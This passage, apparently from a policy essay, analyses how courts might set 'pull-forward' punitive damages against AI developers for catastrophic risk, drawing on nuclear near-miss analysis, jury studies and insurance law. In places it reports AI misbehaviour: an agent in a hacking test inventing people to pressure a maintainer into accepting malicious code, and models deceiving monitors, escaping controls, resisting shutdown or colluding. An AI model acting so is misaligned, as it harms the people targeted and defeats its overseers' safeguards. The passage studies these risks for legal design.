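Switching between a typical jury's value of life and the Transportation Department's changes the award by a factor of 14, but switching between the top and bottom rows changes it by a factor of a million. At $10 million a life, a developer in the top row would owe much less than Anthropic paid to settle its copyright case, and a developer in the bottom row would owe more than half of the world's annual output.

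### The reasonable developer's estimate

In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil defines N as what a reasonable person would have estimated at the time of training or deployment, using the information that the developer had or should have had. The jury would not have to find the true chance of catastrophe, and Weil accepts that there may be no single correct answer. Jurors would hear from experts and choose a figure from the range that a reasonable person could have reached.

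This standard excludes careless and dishonest estimates, but it doesn't give the jury a way to choose among the remaining ones. If reasonable experts could have put the chance anywhere from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 10,000, the jury could choose any award from $8 billion to $8 trillion.

Weil justified his one-in-a-million figure for the clinical trial by telling AXRP that the people who deployed the system couldn't have been sure enough of its alignment to rule out that small a chance of something far worse. This is plausible for a powerful system that nobody fully understands. But people can rarely be that sure of anything, and if the argument applied to every advanced system, each would start with an N of at least $80 billion, however carefully its developer had worked.

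He does leave developers a way to lower the figure. A developer might show that it had good reason to be confident that its system's goals were narrow or limited to the near future, in which case it might not have risked so severe a harm. He doubts that many could show this. The size of the award could therefore depend on who bears the burden of proof. N may be close to zero if the plaintiff must prove that the risk existed, but enormous if the developer must prove that it didn't.

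### Adding up the routes to catastrophe

Weil also suggests building the estimate from smaller pieces. Evaluators would list particular routes by which a system could cause an uninsurable catastrophe. For each route, they would use one set of tests to estimate the chance that the system is capable of following it, and another to estimate the chance that a capable system would do so. Multiplying the two chances by the harm gives the expected harm from that route, and adding up these expected harms gives an estimate of N.

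The following figures are invented:

| Route | Chance it is capable | Chance it follows the route, if capable | Harm | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps someone start a pandemic that kills 100 million people | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | $1 quadrillion | $1 billion |
| Disables power grids for months | 1 in 20 | 1 in 1,000 | $10 trillion | $500 million |
| Escapes control and kills everyone | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | $80 quadrillion | $8 billion |
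| Total | | | | $9.5 billion |

Weil calls the total a lower bound because the system might also cause a catastrophe by an untested route, but this holds only if the figures for the tested routes are not too high. An evaluator who guesses 1 in 100 for the last route's second step, instead of 1 in 10,000, raises the total from $9.5 billion to more than $800 billion. Evaluators can also count the same danger twice, for example by listing disabled power grids and escape from control separately when the system disables the grids as one step in escaping.

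Capability tests are well established. An evaluator can ask a model to find software flaws or plan a laboratory procedure, and then check the result. The chance that a model will misbehave is much harder to measure, because it is so small. If a model behaves well in all of n independent tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Showing that a model fails less than once in a million attempts would therefore take about 3 million tests without a failure.

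Even that many tests would be far too few. If a released model carries out a billion tasks, and each has a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of leading to extinction, the total risk is one in a million. No developer could run enough tests to measure a rate that low. The tests would also have to resemble the real situation closely, and the model would have to behave as it does when nobody is testing it.

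For this reason, Weil would also have experts consider broader signs of danger, such as a model's tendency to seek power, deceive people, resist being shut down or collude with other systems. Experts can use these signs to judge whether one model is more dangerous than another, but not to determine whether a model's risk is one in a million or one in a thousand.

### Existing estimates

Most published estimates of catastrophic risk are for AI as a whole. On AXRP, host Daniel Filan said that many people put the chance of doom above 10 per cent. When Weil asked whether he meant the risk from a specific system, Filan said he perhaps meant AI development in general.

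Two large surveys have the same limitation. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median "superforecaster", someone with an excellent record of predicting world events, gave 0.38 per cent. In late 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed more than 2,700 AI researchers. The median answer was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question's wording, for the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power.

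A court can't turn these figures into an estimate for one defendant by dividing them by the number of systems. If 100 systems share a 5 per cent risk equally, each carries a 1-in-2,000 chance, and N is $40 trillion. If 1,000 systems share a 0.38 per cent risk equally, each carries a chance of about 1 in 260,000, and N is about $300 billion. Neither result is a good estimate for a particular model, because most of the risk presumably comes from a few very capable systems, which may not exist yet.

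Developers assess the risks of their own models, but often in words rather than numbers. In October 2025, Anthropic published a report on whether Claude Opus 4 might act in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe, and judged the risk to be very low but not completely negligible. A lawyer could take "very low" to mean one in a thousand or one in a million. For a catastrophe that would kill 8 billion people, at $10 million a life, the expected harm would be $80 trillion at the first probability and $80 billion at the second. Pull-forward damages would give developers a strong reason not to publish numerical probabilities, because plaintiffs could use them to calculate damages.

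Quantitative models of narrower dangers are closer to what a court would need. In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI, a French non-profit organisation, published models of nine kinds of cyberattack. They split each attack into steps and asked experts how AI would change the number of attackers, their chances of success and the damage. Their approach resembles Weil's method, but it estimates the additional harm from cyberattacks rather than the chance that one AI model will cause an uninsurable catastrophe.

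A court that had estimates for the right system would still have to combine them. Suppose three credible experts put the chance of extinction at 1 in 1,000, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million. If each is equally likely to be right, the average chance is about 1 in 3,000 and N is $27 trillion, nearly all of it due to the highest estimate. Using the middle estimate instead would make N $800 billion. Economists would normally use the average, because it reflects the expected harm, but the plaintiff could then raise the award enormously by finding one credible expert who gives a high estimate.

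### How nuclear regulators measure near misses

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission faces a similar problem, because serious reactor accidents are too rare for it to estimate their likelihood by counting them. Its Accident Sequence Precursor programme, begun in 1979, reviews events at American nuclear plants and calculates how close each came to damaging a reactor's core.

Suppose a storm cuts off a plant's outside power, and one of its two backup generators doesn't start. The analysts treat both failures as certain, since they happened. The second generator worked, but they still give it its usual failure rate, say 1 in 50. If it had failed, there might have been a 1-in-20 chance that the operators wouldn't restore power in time. Multiplying these two probabilities gives a 1-in-1,000 chance of core damage. A real analysis follows many such sequences and adds up their probabilities.

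When analysts find a fault that has existed for some time, they calculate how much it raised the chance of core damage while it lasted. The Commission generally counts an event as a precursor if the result is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The Commission's analysts put the added risk of core damage at about 6 in 1,000.

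A jury would want this kind of figure in a near-miss case. The analysts can produce it because they know which systems must fail before a core melts, and engineers have thousands of reactor-years of records on how often pumps, valves and generators fail. Plants must also report serious events to the Commission, and most reactors run for decades without fundamental changes to their design.

An analyst estimating the risk of an AI catastrophe has no agreed list of the steps between a misbehaving model and a catastrophe, and few failure rates for the steps people have proposed. Companies also replace their models every few months, so records from one model may be of little use in predicting how the next will behave. A more basic difference from nuclear risk is that an AI system may deliberately evade its safeguards. A nuclear analyst can often multiply the failure rates of two generators because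 one usually doesn't affect the other, and can adjust for shared causes such as a flood. But an AI system that deceives one monitor may deceive the second in the same way, so two safeguards that each miss one attack in 100 could together miss nearly one in 100 instead of one in 10,000.

AI analysts do have the advantage of being able to repeat an incident. In AISI's hacking test, an agent invented several people to pressure a software maintainer to accept malicious code. Researchers could run the same model thousands of times in a copy of that situation and count how often it tries this and how often it continues after a refusal. Weil suggested on AXRP that running such evaluations after an incident could help show whether it might have gone much worse.

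Records of past attacks on widely used software could help analysts estimate how long the code would have gone unnoticed and how many computers it would have reached. They might then be able to defensibly estimate the chance of $1 billion in damage. The chance that the damage would go on to cause a collapse of the legal system, or extinction, would still be guesswork. Nuclear analysts face a smaller version of this problem, because core damage does not always harm the public. At Three Mile Island, half of the core melted but very little radiation escaped.

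### Whether the incident should change the estimate

The nuclear calculation takes as given that something has gone wrong. Weil's N is the expected harm at an earlier point, when the developer decided to train or release the system. He has given two different accounts of how a court may use information that emerged after that decision.

In the written proposal, the incident can help evaluators choose which routes to catastrophe to study, but it should not change their estimates of how likely those routes were, because the developer didn't have evidence from the incident when it made its decision. Weil adds that an incident is evidence that the system was dangerous all along, but it also makes that system less likely to cause a catastrophe in future, since its developer will probably withdraw it.

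In his interview a few months later, he said that "we can update on the fact that it failed in this particular way", though not by too much. His reason was that the failure may reveal something about what the developer knew or should have known.

The two accounts agree in the easiest case. Suppose lawyers investigating an incident find pre-release test logs that nobody at the company had read, in which the model deceived its monitor in three out of a thousand trials. The lawyers found the logs because of the incident, but the logs existed when the company made its decision, and a reasonable developer would have read them. Raising N because of them is therefore consistent with the written rule.

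The written rule and the interview conflict when the only new evidence is the failure itself. Suppose that before an incident, one expert's method implied a 1-in-1,000 chance of it and another's implied a 1-in-2 chance. After the incident, the second method looks better. A jury that preferred it for that reason would be using information the developer could not have had, which the written rule forbids and the interview seems to allow.

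Weil's reason for the written rule, fairness to the developer, is a good one. For deterrence, though, the right answer depends on how the court calculates the rest of the award. Suppose that before release, a reasonable developer would have put the chance that its system was misaligned at 1 per cent. Only a misaligned system could cause extinction, and its chance of doing so is 1 in 10,000. The overall risk is therefore one in a million, which makes N $80 billion. The chance of a near miss that ends in a successful lawsuit is 50 per cent for a misaligned system and 1 per cent for a sound one.

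The chance of such a near miss is 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.01, or 1.49 per cent. If it happens, the chance that the system was misaligned rises from 1 per cent to 0.5/1.49, or about 34 per cent. The updated risk of extinction is then about 1 in 30,000, and the expected harm is $2.7 trillion. The table compares four possible awards with what the developer would expect to pay when it released the system:

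| Award after a near miss | Amount | Expected payment at release |
|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | $80 billion | $1.2 billion |
| Updated estimate | $2.7 trillion | $40 billion |
| Original estimate divided by the chance of a near miss | $5.4 trillion | $80 billion |
| Updated estimate divided by the chance of a near miss | $180 trillion | $2.7 trillion |

The correct expected payment is $80 billion. If the court used the original estimate alone, the expected payment would be far too low, because near misses are rare. Dividing that estimate by the probability of a near miss corrects this exactly. If the court used the updated estimate alone, the expected payment would be half the right amount, because half of all misaligned systems never have a near miss. If the court both updated the estimate and divided it, it would charge the developer 34 times too much, because both steps account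 for how unlikely the near miss was.

A court could therefore justify using either the updated estimate or the original one, but should not combine them. Using the updated estimate fits the nuclear method and doesn't require the court to work out the chance of a near miss separately, but the damages would never cover catastrophes that come without warning. Damages based on the original estimate would cover those too, provided the court can find the right number to divide by. Both awards that come close to the right expected payment are in the trillions, more than any developer could pay.

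### A procedure a court could follow

A legislature could settle the size of the harm in advance by setting a value for each life and deciding whether future generations count. Jurors would then have to judge only the probability of the catastrophe.

To keep the estimate tied to the date of release, a court could give its experts only the documents and test results that existed then, plus any test a reasonable developer would have run. To guard against hindsight, it could also appoint some experts who don't know what went wrong and give them a list of several routes to catastrophe, including the one the incident suggested, without telling them which it was. Weil's written rule allows this, because the incident would affect which questions the experts answered but not their answers. However, experts who had not heard about a famous incident would be hard to find.

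The court would also need a rule for disagreement among experts. In an ordinary civil case, a plaintiff must show that a fact is more likely true than not. A jury could apply this standard by finding the highest risk that a reasonable developer would more likely than not have recognised. With the three experts above, it would probably choose the middle estimate and award $800 billion, instead of the $27 trillion that the average gives. Many states require clear and convincing evidence for punitive damages, which would lower the award further. These rules would protect developers from a large award based on one pessimistic expert's estimate, but developers would also pay less than the expected harm whenever a small group of experts saw a danger that most had missed.

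An estimate made before the incident would avoid some of these difficulties. Filan suggested that an official body might test models before release, so that a bad result could later serve as evidence of the risk. Trout's proposed expert survey for setting fees would go further, because it would give a court an estimate for systems of a given size, made before anyone knew which one would fail. The court would then have to decide how much safer or more dangerous the defendant's system was than others of the same size. That question is narrower than the chance of extinction, but the two sides' experts could still differ by a factor of ten or more.

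## Whether a court could estimate the chance that a developer is made to pay

Even if a jury estimated N correctly, the developer would not have expected to pay that much. It pays only if its system causes a payable incident before any catastrophe, someone detects the harm and traces it to the developer, and a plaintiff wins in court. The probability that all of this happens is q. The p in the Polinsky–Shavell formula is the probability of being held liable for harm that has already happened, whereas q also depends on how likely the system is to cause a payable incident before any catastrophe.

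Suppose a system has a 50 per cent chance of causing a payable incident. People would detect 80 per cent of such incidents and trace 80 per cent of the detected ones to the developer, and plaintiffs would win 62.5 per cent of the cases that got that far. Then

q = 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.2

Each figure has to cover only the incidents that passed the previous step. A fraud that cost thousands of people their savings is easier to detect than a small one, and probably easier to win a suit over. A court that multiplied average rates for all AI incidents could therefore set q too low.

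Let A be the total pull-forward damages after a successful suit. When the developer releases the system, it expects to pay qA. For this to equal the expected uninsurable harm,

qA = N, so A = N/q

In the earlier example of a one-in-a-million risk of extinction, N is $80 billion. If q, the chance that the developer is made to pay, is 0.2 and the awards total $80 billion whenever plaintiffs win, the developer expects to pay only $16 billion. It will then refuse a $20 billion safety measure that would remove the whole risk. For the developer to expect to pay $80 billion, the awards have to total $400 billion.

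If the developer expects more than one successful suit, the court should divide N by the expected number of suits. With four expected suits, each award would be $20 billion. On AXRP, Filan said ten near misses would be much better than one, because differences between juries would average out. Developers are also more likely to be able to pay smaller awards.

A plaintiff can also win and collect nothing. Weil (2024) notes in *The limits of liability* that a judgment may be hard to enforce against a foreign developer with few assets in the country where the injuries occurred. For such a company, q must include a fifth factor, the chance of collecting the money.

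### Two readings of Weil's formula

Weil's formula divides each plaintiff's compensation, CP, by a total, CT. Whether the formula corrects for q depends on what CT means, and *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* supports two readings. It first defines CT as the total payable harm "expected" from the defendant's conduct, but later treats the task as measuring the harm the system "has actually done".

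Suppose the system had a 20 per cent chance of causing an incident that did $400 million of harm, and the victims were certain to win. They all suffered the same kind of harm, so the elasticities cancel out.

| Meaning of CT | CT | Total award | Expected payment at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm expected at release | $80 million | $400 billion | $80 billion |
| Harm actually done | $400 million | $80 billion | $16 billion |

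On the first reading, the victims' compensation adds up to five times CT, so the awards add up to five times N. That total looks strange if CP/CT is meant to be a plaintiff's share of a total, but it equals N divided by q, which is what deterrence requires. On the second reading, the developer pays a fifth of what it should.

Weil wants developers to expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause, which favours the first reading. His clinical trial example follows the second, because he splits $2 billion among the hundred patients who sued, regardless of how likely the suit had been. He reasons that the developer will presumably withdraw a system once it has misbehaved, so a court can count the harm done so far. That makes CT easy to measure, but the count does not measure how likely the harm was when the developer released the system.

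The first reading also works for incidents of different sizes. If a system has a 40 per cent chance of a $100 million incident and a 10 per cent chance of a $400 million one, CT is $40 million plus $40 million, or $80 million. The smaller incident leads to an award of $100 billion and the larger one to $400 billion. The developer's expected payment is $40 billion for each, or N in total. The court doesn't have to calculate q separately, but it needs the same probabilities to find CT. Weil thinks estimating CT "should also not be too difficult". That seems right only for harm that has already happened.

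Even the first reading corrects too little if some victims never win. In the four-part example, the chance of a $400 million incident is 50 per cent and q is 0.2. The harm expected at release is $200 million, so the formula gives an award of $160 billion, and the developer expects to pay $32 billion. To raise that expected payment to $80 billion, CT has to be the compensation the developer expects to pay, which is 0.2 × $400 million, or $80 million. Weil calls CP/CT the plaintiff's share of "expected compensatory damages", which allows this reading. A statute based on the formula would need to define CT explicitly, because the choice changes the award by a factor of two and a half.

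### How a court might estimate q

Courts have little practice at estimating the chance that a defendant is made to pay. Craswell cites opinions by Judges Posner and Easterbrook and Justice Breyer that recognised the multiplier as a possible reason for punitive damages, but courts rarely calculate a multiplier.

Yun (2001), in *Publicity and the Optimal Punitive Damage Multiplier*, instead worked backwards from the awards in *BMW v. Gore*, the case of the repainted car. Gore had lost $4,000, and the jury awarded $4 million in punitive damages, close to $4,000 for each of the 983 cars BMW had repainted. If the jury was using the multiplier, it was assuming that only one owner in 984 would collect. Alabama's highest court eventually cut the punitive award to $50,000, for a total of $54,000. Under the simple formula, that total implies a 4,000/54,000 chance of collecting, or about 7 per cent.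 Yun allowed for other owners hearing about the verdict and suing, and found that the final award implied a chance of about 20 per cent for those later owners.

One case therefore implies a chance of 0.1, 7 or 20 per cent. Yun doubts that the courts' reasoning fitted the model. The 0.1 per cent figure probably reflects only the number of cars.

Publicity would matter in an AI case because newspapers would certainly report such a verdict. In one of Yun's examples, a firm has harmed ten people, each of whom has a 10 per cent chance of discovering the harm and then a 50 per cent chance of winning. The simple formula sets punitive damages at 19 times the harm. If each win has a 50 per cent chance of attracting publicity, and publicity raises the chance of discovery to 40 per cent, the right figure falls to about 14 times the harm. Yun suggests that appeal judges could adjust awards according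 to how many other victims had sued since the trial. A trial court could consider how far the harm had spread, what kind of people it affected, and whether the company had issued a recall.

Economists have estimated detection rates for some other wrongs. In 1991, Peter Bryant and Woodrow Eckard used the durations of 184 American price-fixing conspiracies to estimate that the authorities had at most a 13 to 17 per cent chance of catching a conspiracy in any given year. The figure is an upper limit because their data could not include conspiracies that nobody caught.

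An AI developer's logs would allow a similar estimate. Suppose two teams search the same logs independently. The first finds 30 incidents, the second finds 20, and 12 are on both lists. The first team therefore found 60 per cent of the second team's incidents. If it found the same share of all incidents, there were about 50, of which the two teams together found 38. A regulator could also plant simulated incidents and count how many the developer's staff noticed. Both methods would overstate the share of incidents detected if a system was good at hiding what it did, because both teams would tend to miss the same incidents, and the planted ones might be easier to spot than the real ones.

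The chance of an incident is harder to estimate, even with repeated simulations. The chance of winning is also uncertain, because courts have tried few cases like this. Yun could cite a government figure that 77 per cent of health care fraud prosecutions in fiscal year 1997 ended in conviction. There is no comparable record for claims against AI developers, and the success rate would change as courts settled the law.

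If the plaintiff's expert halves each of the four parts of q in the first example, q falls from 0.2 to 0.0125 and the award rises from $400 billion to $6.4 trillion. That is a 16-fold difference, while credible estimates of the chance of extinction can differ by a factor of a thousand or more. The uncertainty about q is therefore probably smaller than the uncertainty about N, but the two multiply. As with p, guesses at q that are right on average still give awards that are too high on average.

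The formula would also give both sides odd incentives at trial. The plaintiff would want to show that the lawsuit had been unlikely to succeed, since a lower q means a higher award. The developer would want to show that an incident had been likely and that somebody would surely have caught it. But if the developer told a jury that it had expected its system to hurt people, the plaintiff could prove recklessness much more easily.

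A rough estimate would be enough under one kind of rule. Craswell points out that if a legal standard is clear, and defendants who meet it can be sure of paying nothing, the penalty only has to be large enough to make them comply. Suppose meeting the standard costs a developer $10 billion and q, the chance that it is made to pay if it doesn't comply, is 0.2. Any award above $50 billion is then enough, provided the developer can pay it. The court would only need to be confident that q was not much lower than its estimate. But the standard would have to make the system safe, and regulators don't know how to write one that does.

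### Awards that the developer can't pay

Dividing by q makes the judgment-proof problem worse. The richest developers could pay an $80 billion award, but they may not be able to pay a $400 billion one.

Anthropic is one of the developers best able to pay. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the money it had on hand at $131 billion. At the end of June, Google and Berkshire Hathaway were the only companies other than banks with larger cash reserves, according to *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026). Anthropic's first sale of shares to the public, in November, raised $81 billion (Krudy, 2026, *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*), but existing shareholders were also selling and would keep the proceeds of their own shares (Anthropic, 2026, *Form S-1 Registration Statement*). Even if all $81 billion had gone to the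 company, the total would be $212 billion, about half of the award.

The table shows what happens if a developer can pay no more than $131 billion. It assumes that the court knows N and q, and that cutting one does not change the other.

| | Award (N/q) | Expected payment if the developer can pay in full | Expected payment if it can pay only $131 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| N is $80 billion and q is 0.2 | $400 billion | $80 billion | $26.2 billion |
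| It halves the risk of extinction | $200 billion | $40 billion | $26.2 billion |
| It halves the chance of being made to pay | $800 billion | $80 billion | $13.1 billion |

A developer that can pay in full saves $40 billion by making its system safer. Hiding incidents saves it nothing, because the court divides by the lower q that results. A developer that can pay only $131 billion saves nothing by halving the risk, but saves $13.1 billion by halving the chance that it is made to pay.

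The $131 billion would cover the award only if q were at least 0.61. Under Weil's rule, near misses must outnumber catastrophes by at least the ratio of the harm to the most anyone can pay. At $10 million a life, extinction would cost about 610,000 times $131 billion, so there would have to be about 610,000 successful near-miss suits for every extinction. In the example, where q is 0.2 and the risk is one in a million, there would be only 200,000.

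Cash on hand is a cautious measure, because a company's owners can lose much more than its cash. Krudy reports that the share sale valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion. If a court ordered it to pay $400 billion and the business was otherwise unharmed, its shares would still be worth about $1.1 trillion, and its owners would have lost the full $400 billion. By that measure, the award would deter Anthropic properly.

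The company would still have to find the money. If it sold new shares, it would have to raise about five times as much as in its record-breaking first sale, just after a jury had found that its product might have caused a deadly catastrophe. The business would probably have lost value too. Anthropic also has large commitments to others. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that the total in its headline excludes a further $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated payments for computing. If the company went bankrupt, suppliers whose contracts it broke could claim against the same assets. In a liquidation under American law, punitive damages are paid only after ordinary creditors.

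If the risk is one in 100,000 instead of one in a million, N is $800 billion and the award is $4 trillion, more than twice Anthropic's value even in November. Most developers are worth less than Anthropic, so the award would exceed what they could pay at much lower risks.

Suing several companies at once makes a plaintiff a little more likely to collect. On AXRP, Filan described a case in which one firm builds a model, a second adapts it and a third sells it. Weil replied that most states let a plaintiff who wins against all three collect the whole sum from any one of them, which helps if one has enough money to pay. In other states, each company owes only its own share.

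### Insurance against punitive damages

Insurance could help a developer pay the award, but many states don't allow it. California and New York bar insurance for punitive damages as a matter of public policy, on the reasoning that a penalty doesn't punish someone who can pass it on. Florida, Illinois and New Jersey generally bar it for the insured's own misconduct, but allow it where the law holds an employer responsible for an employee's misconduct. Delaware, Georgia and Wisconsin generally allow it.

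Anthropic is a Delaware corporation with its main office in San Francisco, so whether it could insure against punitive damages would depend on which state's law governed the policy. Insurers and their customers often include a clause choosing the most favourable law available, and some companies buy separate cover for these damages in Bermuda. A court in a state that bans such insurance might refuse to enforce the clause or the Bermuda cover.

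The reason for banning insurance against punitive damages doesn't apply well to pull-forward damages. Weil wants developers to pay for risk whether or not they behaved badly, and they would also be paying for risk through insurance premiums. A legislature that adopted his rule could sensibly permit the insurance, though this would be easier to defend if it called the payment something other than punitive damages.

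Insurers would still have to offer enough cover at a price developers could pay. With q at 0.2, an insurer that promised to pay a $400 billion award would need a premium of at least $80 billion. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was about $33 billion, the sum of quarterly figures reported by Williams and EconoTimes. In theory, a premium this high is a good result because it would stop a release worth less than the harm it risked, but insurers have nowhere near the capacity to cover such an award. The largest cover OpenAI has reportedly bought for emerging AI risks is up to $300 million, less than 0.1% of the award.

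According to Insurance Journal, OpenAI has also considered setting aside investors' money or creating a captive insurer. Either would ensure some money was available when a court ordered payment, but wouldn't increase the most that OpenAI and its investors could lose unless the investors put in new money.

### Hidden incidents and the duty to report them

A developer can lower every part of q. It can keep few logs or avoid searching the ones it has, let its agents use accounts that outsiders can't connect with the company, and settle early on the condition that the victims keep quiet. A court that knows about all this can remove the benefit by dividing by the lower q, provided the developer can pay the larger award, but the court is least likely to know about the methods that worked best.

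The incidents of July 2026 show how much detection can depend on outsiders. OpenAI took days to connect its agents with the break-in at Hugging Face. According to Porcaro, OpenAI disclosed breaches at other services only after Reuters had reported one of them. Anthropic searched its old transcripts and published what it found without any plaintiff forcing it to. If a $400 billion award had been possible, its lawyers might have advised against the search.

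Some governments now require developers to report incidents. California's law on frontier AI, signed in September 2025, gives them 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, gives them 72 hours. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents, and the EU's voluntary code of practice sets deadlines, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

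These duties should raise q, but probably not by much. California's definition covers four kinds of event, and three of them involve death, injury or a catastrophe that has already happened. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to escape the developer's controls, which counts only if it materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so OpenAI would have to report it only if it fell into the fourth category. Many of the payable incidents that pull-forward damages depend on would not have to be reported.

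The reports also go to officials, not victims. California exempts them from its public records law, so someone who has lost money to an AI agent can't use them to find out whose agent it was. The reporting deadlines start when the developer discovers an incident, so they don't push it to look for incidents. But California's law does protect employees who report serious dangers, and a developer may find it harder to stop a whistleblower than to stop a search of its logs.

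The penalties are also tiny compared with the award. In the four-part example, a developer has a 40 per cent chance of having to pay $400 billion after an incident. If hiding evidence halves that chance, it saves the developer $80 billion on average, while the maximum penalty in California is $1 million per violation. Courts can let jurors assume that records a company deliberately destroyed would have hurt its case, but only if the company had a duty to keep them. A law requiring developers to keep detailed logs might therefore achieve more than a larger fine.

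A legislature could also reward developers for reporting. American antitrust law already does this for cartels. The first member to confess can avoid prosecution and, if it cooperates with the victims, can escape triple damages. In 1994, Louis Kaplow and Shavell set out the general principle that people who report themselves should pay about as much as they would expect to pay if they kept quiet.

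In the four-part example, a developer that keeps quiet after an incident expects to pay 40 per cent of $400 billion, or $160 billion. Damages could therefore be set slightly below that for developers that report promptly. Because the chance of an incident was 50 per cent, the developer would still expect at release to pay almost $80 billion. Courts would also no longer depend on victims to find the harm.

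This works only if the developer can afford the charge. A developer that can pay at most $131 billion would lose all of it by reporting, but only $52 billion on average by keeping quiet. The charge would have to be less than $52 billion to persuade it to report, and at release the developer would then expect to pay about $26 billion for a risk of $80 billion.

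## Whether jurors and judges would apply the formula

Even if experts could give a court defensible figures for the expected uninsurable harm (N) and the chance that the developer has to pay (q), in most American courts a jury would still have to turn them into an award. Researchers ran experiments on how jurors set punitive damages, mostly between 1997 and 2002. Many were by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, or by the economist W. Kip Viscusi. None of those described here concerned AI, but two tested the ideas behind the Polinsky–Shavell formula, and another involved a near miss.

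### Awards that don't follow the probability

In *Do People Want Optimal Deterrence?* (1999), Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman gave 699 residents of Phoenix, Arizona, short accounts of three lawsuits. In one, a drug company had ignored the federal rules on childproof caps, and a five-year-old swallowed most of a bottle of allergy pills. The others involved a careless surgeon and faulty car steering. Each defendant made about $150 million a year and already owed $200,000 in compensation. Participants chose only the punitive damages.

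The researchers varied how often victims in such situations obtain compensation. Each participant saw all three rates, each with a different lawsuit.

| Victims who obtain compensation | Punitive damages under the formula | Average award |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $19.8 million | $894,000 |
| 1 in 10 | $1.8 million | $973,000 |
| 1 in 5 | $800,000 | $1,012,000 |

The averages are geometric means, which give less weight to a few huge awards. Under the formula, the award in the top row should be about 25 times the award in the bottom row, but participants awarded slightly less in the top row than in the bottom, a difference that could be due to chance. Their instructions mentioned deterrence but didn't explain why a low chance of compensation calls for a larger award. The experiment therefore shows that people don't arrive at the multiplier by themselves, but it doesn't show that they would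 refuse to use it.

The researchers also questioned 84 law students at the University of Chicago, where first-year courses teach the economics of deterrence. The students read about a judge who cancelled $300,000 in punitive damages against a reckless employer because the injured worker had been certain to receive compensation. The judge's decision was correct under the formula, but 84 per cent of the students disagreed with it. Three-quarters also rejected a plan to raise tax penalties in Utah to make up for its having fewer tax agents than California.

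Neither question was a neutral test. The employer's safety practices were "grotesquely reckless", so a student could accept the formula in other cases and still want punishment here. The tax plan would have treated people in two states differently for the same offence. Jurors would face the opposite problem with a careful AI developer, because the formula could require an enormous award against a company that had done nothing outrageous.

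### Jurors who received the formula

In *The Challenge of Punitive Damages Mathematics*, Viscusi (2000) gave 353 jury-eligible people numerical instructions for setting punitive damages in a series of cases. Only a small minority reached the correct figure for deterrence. Many followed a request from the plaintiff's lawyer or a news report of a similar award.

*Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?* (Feigenson 2003) describes the instructions that Polinsky and Shavell drafted. Jurors had to estimate the defendant's chance of escaping liability, find it in a table, and multiply the compensation by the number beside it. They then chose a separate amount for punishment and set the final award somewhere between the two amounts.

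Fifteen per cent of jurors gave the right deterrence figure, 78 per cent gave a wrong one and 7 per cent gave none. When the defendant had a 99 per cent chance of escaping liability, the table gave a multiplier of 99, but jurors' figures implied one of less than 2. If a court added punitive damages of that size to compensation, the defendant would expect to pay less than 3 per cent of the harm.

Feigenson partly blames the instructions, which ran to several hundred words of difficult prose. He cites an antitrust experiment in which jurors who were told that the law would triple their award gave more if they were also told why it did so and why they shouldn't reduce the award to offset the tripling. A good explanation can therefore make a difference.

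A court could also ask jurors only for the probability and do the multiplication itself. But jurors who knew the formula could choose whatever probability produced the award they wanted. Jurors in an AI case would also have a harder task than the Phoenix participants, who were given the probability. Under Weil's formula, they would have to estimate N and the elasticities from conflicting expert evidence.

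### Shared outrage and erratic awards

In *Assessing Punitive Damages* (1997), Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade asked 899 people to judge product liability cases. People of different races, incomes, ages and levels of education largely agreed about how outrageous each defendant's conduct was and how severely to punish it, but they disagreed widely about how much money to award. In *The outrage heuristic* (2024), Sunstein gives the example of a group that rates a defendant's misconduct at 4 out of 6 and might award $500,000, $2 million or $10 million.

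The researchers attribute this to the dollar scale, which has no upper limit and no reference point. People rating the brightness of lights have the same difficulty unless they are given a standard light for comparison. Jurors therefore look for a number to start from. In an experiment Feigenson describes, the defendant had already paid $24.5 million in compensation for an environmental accident. The median punitive award was $15 million when the plaintiff's lawyer suggested $15 million to $50 million, and $50 million when the lawyer suggested $50 million to $150 million. In an AI case, the jury might hear that extinction would cost $80 quadrillion, and jurors could start from that number.

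In *Deliberating about Dollars* (2000), a study of about 3,000 people, Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade found that deliberation made awards larger and more erratic. Members of six-person juries wrote down their own figures before deliberating. In 27 per cent of cases, the jury's award was at least as high as the highest of those figures. For a man who nearly drowned on a defective yacht, the median individual figure was $450,000 and the median jury award was $1 million. The researchers suggest that arguments for a higher award are more persuasive than arguments for a lower one.

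### Hindsight and very small risks

Weil's proposal requires a jury to estimate the risk as it appeared before the incident. In *What Juries Can't Do Well*, Hastie and Viscusi (1998) tested a similar task with 277 mock jurors and 95 state judges. In the scenario, a safety agency had ordered a railway to stop using a stretch of track. Some participants decided whether to lift the order. Others learned that a train had since had an accident there, causing $24 million of damage in one version, and decided whether the railway should pay punitive damages.

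| | Decided against the railway before an accident | Decided against it after an accident |
|---|---|---|
| Mock jurors | 33% | 67% |
| Judges | 15% | 25% |

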